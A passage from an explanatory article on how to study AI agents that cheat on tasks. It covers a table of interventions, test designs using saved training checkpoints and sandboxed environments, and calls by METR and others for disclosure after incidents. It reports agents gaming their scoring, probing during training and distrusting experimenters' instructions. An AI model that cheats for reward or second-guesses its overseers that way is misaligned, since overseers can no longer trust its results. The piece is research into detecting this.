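| Describe it as a cautious auditor, not a hacker | Little change | Little change | Large drop |
| Keep the instruction and retrain without rewarded cheating | Little change | Large drop | Little change |

The tests work only if the agent believes what it is told, and the Hugging Face case shows that it may not. Those agents trusted their own reading of a research paper about how the scoring would work. An experimenter could check the agent's written reasoning for signs of doubt and let it complete several unscored runs first. The tests should include solvable tasks, where none of these explanations predicts much cheating, and should run in a simulated environment with no access to anyone else's systems.

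Retraining a large model several times is expensive, but developers usually save copies of a model during training. OpenAI could give a series of these copies the same ExploitGym tasks with the same prompt. It found that probing increased during training, but it measured this on the training tasks, whose mixture may have changed. Using fixed tasks would rule out that explanation. Later copies are also more capable, so the comparison would need to account for capability, as Everitt and colleagues do when they measure how fully a model uses its capabilities.

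According to The Decoder, METR has asked for investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Outsiders can't answer these questions from transcripts alone. They would also need the saved models and the records of what earned a reward, and in the zoo case they would first need to know which models were running. Howard-Jones has suggested that companies agree on a common set of facts to disclose after every incident. The exact instruction, the model and the rewards it was trained on would be a useful start.
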